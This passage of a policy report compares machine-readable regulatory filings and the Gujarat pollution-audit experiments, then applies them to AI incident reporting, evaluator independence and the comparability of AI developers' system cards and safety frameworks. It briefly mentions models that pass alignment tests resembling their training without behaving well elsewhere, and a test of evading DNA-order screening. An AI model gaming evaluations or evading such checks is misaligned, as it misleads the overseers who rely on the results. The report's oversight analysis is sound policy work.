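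After the switch, the SEC became more likely to send letters to the large companies, relative to the small ones. It also sent its first letter sooner and raised more accounting and other topics. The effect was stronger for companies whose financial year ended in December, when reviewers are busiest, and for those assigned to SEC offices with many companies to review. We would expect this pattern if the format saved reviewers time. It also fits Gunny and Hermis's finding that reviewers seemed to drop minor points during the busy season.

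The size of the effect is uncertain. Xu reports a 52% increase. If that is relative to the average of 2.5 letters per 100 reports, it means about 1.3 more letters per 100 reports. But the main coefficient in the same model implies that the odds of a letter nearly tripled.

Large companies could also have received more letters for reasons unrelated to the format, especially as the study runs into the spring of 2020, when the pandemic began. To test this, Xu compared companies near the $700 million threshold and repeated the analysis with a false start date two years earlier, which showed no effect. These checks make the result more believable. But when Xu split the sample by how comparable companies' statements were, the effect was not statistically significant in either half, so it may be fragile.

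The study also compares an improved version of XBRL with an older one, since all these companies had already been tagging their accounts for years. More letters do not necessarily mean better reviews. Some of the extra letters may have been about tagging errors, although the rise in accounting topics suggests many were not.

### Three other formats

Drug safety reports use an international standard called E2B, which has coded fields for the drug, the patient's reaction, its seriousness and the dates, and a case identifier. The FDA's disproportionality scores depend on such codes because software can count cases of liver failure only if reports describe it the same way. The identifier helps staff match duplicate reports about the same patient.

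Medical device manufacturers have had to submit reports through the FDA's electronic system, eMDR, since 2015. A contractor no longer has to type each report into the database, so reports can reach analysts sooner. However, reports can still have gaps, as the 2018 reports on Essure did, and many still arrive late.

Reports on wastewater suit a standard format much better. US factories and sewage works with permits to discharge into rivers regularly report what they release, and since the end of 2016 most have had to do so electronically. The permit usually sets a numerical limit for each pollutant and a date for each report, so software can flag readings above the limit and reports that have not arrived. EPA cannot flag a missing section 8(e) chemical notice, because it does not know when to expect one. But wastewater operators take their own samples, and these checks do not catch a false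 reading below the limit.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send the European Commission a "statement of reasons", in a uniform format, whenever they remove or restrict something a user has posted. Each entry in the resulting public database records, among other things, the type of restriction, the reason, and whether software made the decision. The database has accumulated billions of entries since 2023.

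The volume of entries is this high because the law covers every decision, but platforms could hardly have complied without a format that their own software can fill in. Anyone can now calculate how often a platform says it removed posts automatically. Judging whether those removals were right is much harder, because the entries do not include the posts. Platforms also choose the category for each decision, so a difference between two platforms may reflect how they fill in the form.

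| Format | Faster review | More complete | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBRL | Probably; first letters came sooner | Letters covered more topics | Unclear |
| E2B and eMDR | Yes, with less retyping | Partly; device reports still have gaps | Better counting of cases, but no proof of cause |
| Discharge reports | Yes, for checks against limits | Yes; missing reports are easy to see | No; operators still take the samples |
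| Digital Services Act database | Yes for counts, no for single decisions | Yes, if platforms report every decision | Hard to check without the posts |

Only the judgements on XBRL draw on a comparison with a control group. The others are based mainly on how the formats work and on gaps that remained after agencies introduced them.

### When a format helps

Standard formats work best when people already agree on the concepts being reported. Accountants had rules for revenue and profit long before anyone gave them machine-readable tags. NHTSA's codes for vehicle parts were also uniform, but carmakers could plausibly file the same airbag fault under several of them, so the counts for each code were of little use.

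Checks on submission are most useful for mistakes the sender would want to fix, like a wrong sign or a miscalculated fee. They are much weaker against a company with something to hide, which could pass the European Chemicals Agency's completeness check even with a poor excuse for skipping a test.

An agency also needs staff who know what to look for in the data. NHTSA's analysts had plenty of counts but could not tell which of their results were significant. An electronic version of the SEC's Form 17-H would have cleared the backlog of brokers' paper filings, but the SEC would still have needed people who could work out which brokers were in danger.

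### Incident reports on AI

Volunteers currently keep the best-known records of AI incidents, and they do not agree on what to count. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares two databases that collect mostly media reports. The AI Incident Database had 547 incidents in September 2023. AIAAIC had more than 1,100 entries by July 2023, but it also includes "controversies". The two also define harm differently, so analysts cannot simply merge them or use one to check a trend in the other. Dixon and Frase also found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had led to missing incidents and to data that analysts could not compare.

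*Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* proposes a shared approach to reporting for governments. It comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that often develops common standards. Countries would report incidents in the same way but remain free to respond as they like. The OECD studied existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls, and identified 88 possible criteria for describing an incident or an AI system. It cut these to 29 based on how relevant and common they were and on advice from policymakers and experts. Only seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident.

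Keeping the mandatory part short is sensible, because someone who has just discovered a serious problem may not know the answers to 29 questions, and a long form encourages guessing. But the more answers senders leave out, the less an agency can compare. The agency could require seven answers at first and more once the company has investigated.

Common fields also do not determine which events companies must report. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" differs from California's "critical safety incident", so even identical forms would produce different counts. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A form designed for single events may also miss harm that builds up slowly across many users, such as psychological harm from long chatbot conversations.

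A shared identifier for each incident would probably be as useful as any of the descriptive fields. The 547 incidents in the AI Incident Database came with 2,813 reports, or about five each. An official who counted reports would mistake heavy press coverage for frequent harm. Once linked, the extra reports can still be useful. Wei and Heim describe a study of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had already submitted.

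One reporting system can also have different forms for different senders, as Wei and Heim note of MedWatch, the FDA's drug safety reporting programme. An AI developer could supply the model's version and the safeguards in place, while a user might only be able to describe what happened. If both forms share a few fields, such as the product and the date, an agency can match the reports.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

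Developers' own evaluations are harder to report in a standard format than incidents. STREAM, a standard for reporting these evaluations, starts with chemical and biological dangers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for a model. The criteria cover the danger a test relates to, how it was written and marked, how hard testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, the model's results, how they compare with people's, and the conclusions.

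A developer's report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and none otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues preferred narrow questions to discourage empty compliance, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key, and not just how the developer made the test.

STREAM is a checklist for human readers, with a template for developers, so it is not yet machine-readable. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in the spring of 2025, before the standard existed. For 16 of the 23 criteria they summarised, at least one document contained an evaluation that met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one contained an evaluation that met it fully. None of the documents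 met the other seven, which include giving example questions from the tests and stating a concrete result that would prove the developer's conclusion wrong.

Even with a detailed scoring guide, Reed and colleagues felt they could not avoid subjective judgement. For most evaluations, two of them scored each criterion separately, then all three discussed the differences and settled a few by majority vote. A regulator could do this for a handful of documents a year, but it requires much more judgement than checking a filing fee.

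A standard field for a test score can hide a model's progress. OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology. It had used a version with one correct answer to each question. On the harder version that the test's makers recommended, in which the model must pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If a form had a single field for the score on this test, a software comparison of OpenAI's figures would show no improvement in the newer model, o3. A second field for the version would prevent a false comparison with other companies' scores, but it would not reveal the improvement. Someone who knew the test would have to ask for the results from the harder version.

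Adding up a report's STREAM points would also be a mistake. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed, and that nobody should use STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe. A busy official might be tempted to do so because a total is much easier to compare than a set of arguments.

### Which parts of a risk argument fit in fields

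Plenty of useful information about AI models is simple enough to tag. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register their most capable models with the government and confirm or update the entries twice a year. Some of the proposed entries, such as a model's size and the amount of computing used to train it, would suit tagging almost as well as public float does. Others, such as a description of security standards, would still be prose even in a tagged field.

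AI evaluations include both details that fit standard fields and details that need prose. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to state which system they tested and which metrics they used. It also asks for the test's purpose and limitations, which usually need explaining.

Consider a developer's argument that its model could not help a beginner make a biological weapon, because the model did badly on a test of laboratory skills. Its parts divide roughly as follows:

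| Part of the argument | What fits in a field | What an expert has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Assumed skill and budget of the attacker | Whether developers should worry more about someone else |
| The test | Name, version, number of questions | Whether the questions resemble the real work |
| The testers' effort | Model version, number of attempts, safeguards on or off | Whether a determined user would get more out of the model |
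| The result | Score, margin of error, human score, threshold | Whether the threshold is in the right place |
| The conclusion | Risk level, date, who approved it | Whether it follows from the rest |

McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skills in laboratory troubleshooting. The developer registered this threshold with an outside party before the test. Software could check that the registration predated the test and that the score was below 60%. But about 30% of the questions concerned a narrow set of techniques that most attackers would not use, and a biologist would have to judge how much that weakens the evidence.

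Links between parts are the hardest thing to capture in a standard format. NHTSA's codes covered separate parts of a car, so they had no place for the state trooper's suspicion that the Cobalt's ignition switch had disabled its airbags. An AI system might pass separate tests of its biological knowledge and its ability to use laboratory software, yet be dangerous because it can combine the two. A standard form would reveal this danger only if its designers had already thought of the combination.

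AI evaluation also changes much faster than accounting. A benchmark can become too easy within about a year, after which a regulator learns little from its score. An agency could set the fields that rarely need revision, such as the developer's name, the model's version and the date, by law and keep the list of tests in guidance that it can update quickly.

Inline XBRL is a useful model for machine-readable disclosures. A developer could tag the scores, dates and test versions where they appear in its system card, next to the explanation of what they mean. Officials could then search many documents for, for example, every AI model that passed a threshold its developer had set in advance, and read the explanation beside each score. A separate form would be easier to build, but busy staff might read only the form and miss the explanation.

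## Independent auditors and extra inspections: two field experiments in Gujarat

A standard format does not help if the figures in it are false. The Indian state of Gujarat required about 2,000 factories to send its pollution regulator a yearly audit report in a fixed format, with readings for a set list of pollutants. Officials did not trust the reports, so they gave most of them only a token review. From 2009, four economists ran two randomised experiments with the regulator. One changed how factories got their auditors, and the other increased government inspections.

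### Audits that nobody believed

In the mid-1990s the Gujarat Pollution Control Board had fewer than 150 technical officers for more than 10,000 plants, according to *Fighting Pollution with Data* (Pande and Datla 2016). Farmers sued over industrial waste on their land, and in 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire outside auditors. An auditor would visit each plant three times a year, take air and water samples, and report to both the plant and the board, which would gain thousands of measurements without hiring more staff.

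In 2005 a group of plant owners sued to end the scheme, complaining that the board never acted on the reports. The court refused in 2010 and told the board not to let the data "collect dust in the archives". The board had in fact cut off power and water to some plants because of their audits, but its officials found most reports too formulaic to act on.

The plants chose and paid their auditors, who competed mainly on price. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the samples they reported. One auditor who refused to join the bidding told Pande and Datla that plants had "frankly zero" incentive to report their true pollution.

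The scheme already had rules to keep auditors honest. Auditors could not work as consultants for the plants they audited, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the board could withdraw the licence of anyone who filed false readings. But auditors known for leniency still won more business.

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 small and medium-sized plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 for a new system that ran for two years, and left the other 240 under the old one.

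Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a fund they had raised. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

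Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants under the old system, without warning their auditors.

| System | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to rechecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | About 85% | About 56% | 29 points |
| Random assignment, fixed pay and rechecks | About 67% | About 62% | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The old system had been especially inaccurate for soot and dust from boilers, where auditors reported only 7% of plants over the limit and the rechecks found 59% over it. Auditors also avoided reporting figures that looked too good. Under the old system, 73% of their soot and dust readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. This pattern was weaker under the new system, where the shares were 39%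 and 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the plant. These auditors already knew how to take a sample, so training them would have done little to prevent false reports.

### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread around their average). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. One water measure was biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen the waste uses up as it decays. If it also fell by 0.30 standard deviations, the drop was about 61 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste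 got no further treatment, or twice the legal limit of 30.

EPIC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, puts the overall fall in pollution at 28%. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, since the same plants had polluted heavily before. The comparison also covers fewer plants than the main sample, at most 236, because it leaves out those getting extra inspections in the other experiment.

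The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which cut their pollution but often stayed above the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of its responses to readings of up to 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70% of its responses to readings above ten times the limit.

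The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, fixed pay, rechecks and bonuses, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Auditors reported much more pollution once the bonuses began, which is some evidence that the bonuses mattered on their own. But the parts probably depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, the threat of rechecks would have to outweigh the prospect of winning business by being lenient. If nobody rechecked the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the figures.

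### Twice as many inspections

The other experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), covered 960 plants, including the 473 in the audit experiment. The researchers doubled the rate of government inspections at half of the 960 plants. The board normally chose which plants to visit, but the researchers required it to assign the extra visits at random.

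In 2008, the plants had received an average of about 1.2 inspections each, and around 40% had received fewer than the rules prescribed. Yet doubling the inspection rate only slightly increased compliance. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a difference in average pollution of 0.016 standard deviations among plants that had not also received a letter reminding them of the limits. The margin of error includes a reduction of nearly 0.2, so extra inspections might have reduced pollution almost as much as the new audits did. The letter made no measurable difference either.

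The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose, which also limited their effect on penalties. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were getting extra inspections, and they treated similar findings alike in both groups. They took no further action about 83% of the time. An extra visit was therefore likely to lead to a severe penalty only if the plant happened to be very dirty.

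Duflo and colleagues think extra inspections achieved little because the board was already using its own inspections well. They estimate that the board visited half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. In their simulations, inspections assigned by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, which did not test extra visits chosen by the board.

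They also found that the board had poor information about how much plants polluted. An example with invented numbers shows how both findings can be true. Suppose that 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and that the board can make ten visits. Random visits would find one of the 10 on average. If the board finds three, it does three times as well as chance but still misses seven.

Inspections also create follow-up work. The board inspected one plant in September 2008 and took four months to order it closed. The plant installed new equipment, but after two more visits the board ordered it to close again. The board let it reopen in June 2009, after a fourth inspection. An agency that doubles its initial inspections but not the staff who follow them up may only move the delay to a later step.

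### Better information or more people

The audit experiment makes a good case for an agency that distrusts its filings to fix them before hiring more people to collect information. Gujarat got much more accurate readings largely from the same audit firms. Duflo and colleagues estimate the new system's cost at about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cutting pollution, and its benefits at $7,300, though they call these numbers "far from definitive".

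The inspection experiment is a weaker argument against hiring because it assigned extra visits at random, which is probably not how a sensible official would use them. It does suggest that a rule requiring equal attention to every company can waste the time of staff who know where to look. The SEC's three-year review rule has some of this drawback. A small number of random checks is still worthwhile, because they show what an agency misses when it chooses whom to inspect. The researchers used random checks this way when they rechecked the auditors.

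The two remedies also work together. With accurate audits, the board would know which plants to inspect, so each visit would be more useful. If the board cannot trust the auditors, it has to rely on what its own inspectors already know.

In January 2015 Gujarat adopted a revised scheme with random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, published by 3ie, which funded the research. Whether the gains will last is less certain, because the experiment ran for only two years and Duflo and colleagues warned that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

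India introduced national audit rules in August 2025. The rules assign auditors at random and bar them from projects in which they have a personal or financial interest, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country will also need pooled fees, so that companies do not pay their auditors directly. The audit experiment supports this, since Gujarat's older rules against conflicts of interest had not produced honest reports.

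### Who should choose and pay AI evaluators

AI developers often decide which outside groups test a model before release, how long they have and what they can see. Some evaluators charge developers for this work, while others rely on donations or public money. Even an evaluator that takes no fee is under some pressure, because a developer that dislikes its report can refuse it access to the next model. Auditors in Gujarat faced similar pressure, because the plants they audited could decline to hire them again.

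A government could remove much of this pressure by charging developers a levy, choosing the evaluators itself and guaranteeing them access. The audit experiment did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money themselves. Laws on AI auditors and verification bodies, such as California's, have to settle who pays the evaluators, who chooses them and what access they get.

Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but far fewer groups can test an advanced AI model for biological dangers, for example, and they need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better when auditors need such time, as they do to learn a company's accounts. A regulator could assign an evaluator to a developer for several years and then replace the evaluator regardless of its findings.

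The rechecks are the hardest part to apply to AI. Two competent people who sample the same pipe in the same week should usually get similar readings, and the law sets a limit for those readings. Some AI results are also repeatable, since a second team with the same model version, questions and settings should get nearly the same benchmark score. But a matching score only confirms that the developer reported the result correctly. A recheck of OpenAI's virology scores for o1 and o3 could have confirmed them without revealing the progress that the harder version of the test showed.

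Many safety claims have no agreed measurement. Suppose a developer says that its model cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon. One team may try for a day and get no dangerous help, while a more skilful team gets it within a week. In Gujarat, auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with the recheck, which made sense because the recheck was close to the truth. With AI, the same bonus could penalise an evaluator for finding a danger that the second team missed. Evaluators would learn to run only the usual tests.

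It is easier to check that a danger exists than that it doesn't. An evaluator who gets a model to do something dangerous can hand over the exact instructions, and another team can try them. A regulator could therefore pay a bonus for serious problems that others can reproduce. It would have to define "serious" narrowly, or evaluators would send it many trivial faults. When an evaluator finds nothing, the regulator could sometimes ask a second team to search without seeing the first team's methods. If that team also finds nothing, the first result becomes more believable, but both teams may have overlooked the same thing.

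Better evaluations would also require an agency that can act on them. In the year before the audit experiment, the Gujarat board cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits. The dirtiest plants had good reason to expect an accurate report to cost them money. An AI developer would have less reason to fix a problem if the agency reading the evaluation could not fine the developer or delay a release.

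## How long and how varied AI developers' safety documents are

Officials who read AI developers' safety documents have far fewer to get through than the FDA, which receives millions of short reports a year, but some of the documents are as long as a book. In June 2026 Anthropic published a 319-page system card for its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many system cards, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that he had to skip parts because of the length.

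### Counting the pages

| Document | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 system card | June 2024 | 6 pages of test results |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card | February 2025 | Just over 40 pages |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 system card | May 2025 | 120 pages |
| Claude Mythos Preview system card | April 2026 | More than 200 pages |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card | June 2026 | 319 pages |
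| Anthropic's risk report | August 2026 | At least 83 pages |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card | September 2026 | At least 210 pages |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card | September 2026 | A web page without page numbers |
| Meta's safety framework | Late 2025 version | At least 15 pages |
| Google DeepMind's safety framework | Late 2025 version | At least 10 pages |
| Safety frameworks of 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (China) | December 2025 | Not published |

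Anthropic's cards are the easiest to measure because they are PDFs with numbered pages. The counts for Claude 3.5 and Mythos Preview come from Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026). Willison's *System Card* (2025) lists the May 2025 card at 120 pages, nearly three times as long as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card. Counts marked "at least" use the highest page number in a document's contents list or, for Meta and Google DeepMind, the highest page quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

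Newer cards aren't always longer. September's was probably about a third shorter than June's. It has about 390,000 characters, or roughly 60,000 words at 6.5 characters per word, including the space. Model cards on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share an AI model, are usually much shorter. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) measured 1.2 million of them and found a median of 238 words. The longest had about 2.8 million words, so length alone is a poor guide to how much a developer has disclosed.

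### How many hours it would take

Anthropic publishes a system card with every model release, and it released at least nine models or pairs of models between April and November 2026. The three of those cards in the table above total about 729 pages, and the risk report adds at least 83 pages. The estimate below assumes 280 words a page, as in the September card, and that the other six cards were either as long as the May 2025 card (120 pages) or the average of the three (243 pages).

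| Reading speed | Hours if the other six cards have 120 pages each | Hours if they have 243 pages each |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words a minute (ordinary reading) | 36 | 53 |
| 100 words a minute (careful reading) | 71 | 106 |
| 50 words a minute (studying the tables and following references) | 143 | 212 |

The lower figures may be more accurate, because some releases matter less than others. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 came out three weeks after the 319-page card, for a model that did not advance the company's most capable line.

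The total for the whole industry is a guess. If all other developers together published twice as much as Anthropic, one employee would need about 210 to 320 hours, or five to eight working weeks, to read everything carefully once. This is a light load by the standards of the FDA or the SEC. The EPA spends about seven hours on each chemical hazard notice, and a careful reading of the September card would take about ten hours.

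Comparing the documents takes much longer than reading them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that their team took a year to produce an edition covering 13 companies. They spent much of that time corresponding with the companies, which an official who wanted comparable answers would also have to do.

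A specialist needs only part of each card. In the September card, 16 pages cover chemical and biological weapons, 14 cover cybersecurity, 49 cover alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), 27 cover the model's possible welfare, and 40 cover general abilities such as programming. A biologist could read the 16 relevant pages in about 45 minutes, but that is little help to an office without a biologist.

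### Following the references

Readers need other documents to understand those 16 pages fully. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers them to earlier cards for full descriptions of three of its biological tests, and to the August risk report for why the remaining risk is low but not negligible. The rules that Anthropic applies are in two other documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework. This avoids repetition, but the biologist would need more than 45 minutes to read the 16 pages and the material they rely on.

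Inconsistent model names can also make it hard to tell which documents cover the same model. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, and Anthropic included METR's summary in the system card. According to METR (2026), the summary contains its observations as of September 23, and a later assessment draws on much more internal information. That assessment refers to the version METR tested as "Model 3 Early". An official who searched it for "Mythos 5.2" might not realise that it covered the same model.

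The later assessment bears on Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The September card gave two reasons why the model did not cross it, including that Anthropic saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress due to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says that METR's assessment put the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3. Anthropic decided that the November model did not cross the threshold either, and Mowshowitz disagrees. An official would need the separate assessment to follow the dispute.

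Developers also publish in different places. Willison linked directly to the PDF of Anthropic's May 2025 card because he couldn't find a page introducing it on the company's website. OpenAI puts its cards on the web and may publish a separate overview of the same launch. Some models don't have their own card. According to *Canonical Provider Documentation* (2026), a list compiled by the software vendor Ask Sage, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shared the card of a third, and GPT-4.1 had only a launch post.

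### Cards that change after release

| Card | Published | Revised | Examples of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | April 8 | Removed a quotation that came from a different model; corrected an outside group's findings |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | June 11 | Corrected the model's name on three sets of figures and the setting behind one result |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | September 9 | Explained how the alignment tests related to training; added limitations |

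The changes listed for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are mostly small. OpenAI made more important changes to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The revised version identifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training the model. This affects how much weight a good result deserves, because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere. OpenAI also added that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

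An official who read the card on launch day would have missed both points. These three cards at least have change logs, so a reader can find what changed without comparing versions line by line. An agency that relies on a card should still keep a dated copy of the version it read.

### Different lists of risks

Twenty companies had agreed to international safety commitments that included publishing a safety framework. According to METR, 12 of them had published one by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including the three Chinese developers in the table of lengths. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on devices.

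METR looked for common elements in the 12 frameworks, such as the conditions under which a company would stop developing a model. The table shows seven of them. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Main risks in its framework | Conditions for halting development | Aim to test a model's full abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Yes | Yes |
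| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated AI research | No | Yes |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | No | No |
| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination, insecure code | No | No |

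METR recorded only whether it found each element in a company's framework, as a "yes" or a "no". It did not grade the elements, so a company could get a "yes" for vague conditions that it would be unlikely ever to meet.

Some of the variety is reasonable. Cohere concentrates on the harms that particular uses of its models could cause, so its framework looks different from one about catastrophes. But an official who wants to know whether companies are prepared for the same danger first has to work out which documents cover it, and under what name.

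### Biological weapons at three developers

Nearly all the frameworks cover the risk that a model will help with biological weapons, so it is a good risk to compare. The table shows the lowest threshold for such help at three developers. The thresholds for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from METR's quotations, and Anthropic's comes from the September card.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
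|---|---|---|---|
| Name | CB-1 | High | CBRN uplift level 1 |
| Who receives help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People or groups with low to medium resources |
| What the help leads to | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
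| Compared with | Not stated in the definition | Tools available in 2021 | Having no generative AI |

These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model could teach a novice to make a known pathogen but not to spread it. The model might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, which also mentions deploying the pathogen. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much extra harm the knowledge could cause, which it could not determine from a test score.

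Developers also use similar words to mean different things. OpenAI rates a model "critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of weapon, or could complete the whole process of making a biological weapon without a person. Microsoft's "critical" level also includes making it much easier for someone with little skill to use a known weapon, which is closer to what OpenAI calls "high". Google DeepMind calls all of its thresholds "critical capability levels".

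A single company's thresholds can also change over time. In late 2025, Anthropic's higher threshold concerned help for state weapons programmes. By September 2026 it had become CB-2, which a model reaches if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the update. A 2025 finding that a model was below the higher threshold therefore does not automatically apply to CB-2.

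Test results are just as hard to compare. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that include images. OpenAI reported 59% for o3 in the spring of 2025, but it appears to have used the easier version of the test, in which each question has one correct answer.

Anthropic probably used the harder version, because it compares its model's score with a human expert average of 22%, and guessing would score almost that much on the easier version. On the harder version, o3 scored 44%. Even so, Anthropic's 58% and o3's 44% are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic tested an earlier copy of its model with the safeguards removed, and the two companies may have used different settings.

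Changing only the test software can reverse the ranking of two models. With Anthropic's old software for this test, its Opus 5 model beat Mythos 5 by 59% to 56%, but after a recent update Mythos 5 won by 59% to 55%. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right, but an official who saw only one pair of scores could easily have concluded that one model was better.

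The other results in the September card have no obvious counterpart elsewhere. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, it met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. It would have had to meet them for all ten to cause even low concern. Anthropic doubts that this test measures anything useful and plans to drop it, after which regulators will no longer be able to track the score from card to card.

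Experts also rated how much the model helped them, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemists judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No one judged it comparable to a world-leading expert. Such ratings depend on who gives them as well as on the model, so another developer's panel might score the same model quite differently. A reporting standard like STREAM would make these differences easier to see, but it would not make the scores comparable.

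Even two cards from one developer can be hard to compare. In September, Anthropic described a 16-hour exercise in which five teams planned how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. In November, it described 16-hour exercises on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Mowshowitz agreed that the November model did not cross the CB-2 threshold but wanted to know what kind of higher number would have.

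### What the documents leave out

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes in method. Wan and colleagues revised the questions and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies that did not submit a report. But every company whose change they list scored lower, with drops ranging from 2 points at Amazon to 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral. Some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose.

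| Group in 2025 | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Anthropic scored in the middle group in the same year that it published a 120-page card, so long documents do not guarantee a high score. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training, and about how people use their models after release. Most reported many tests of abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, and a good result shows little if the model has already seen the questions.

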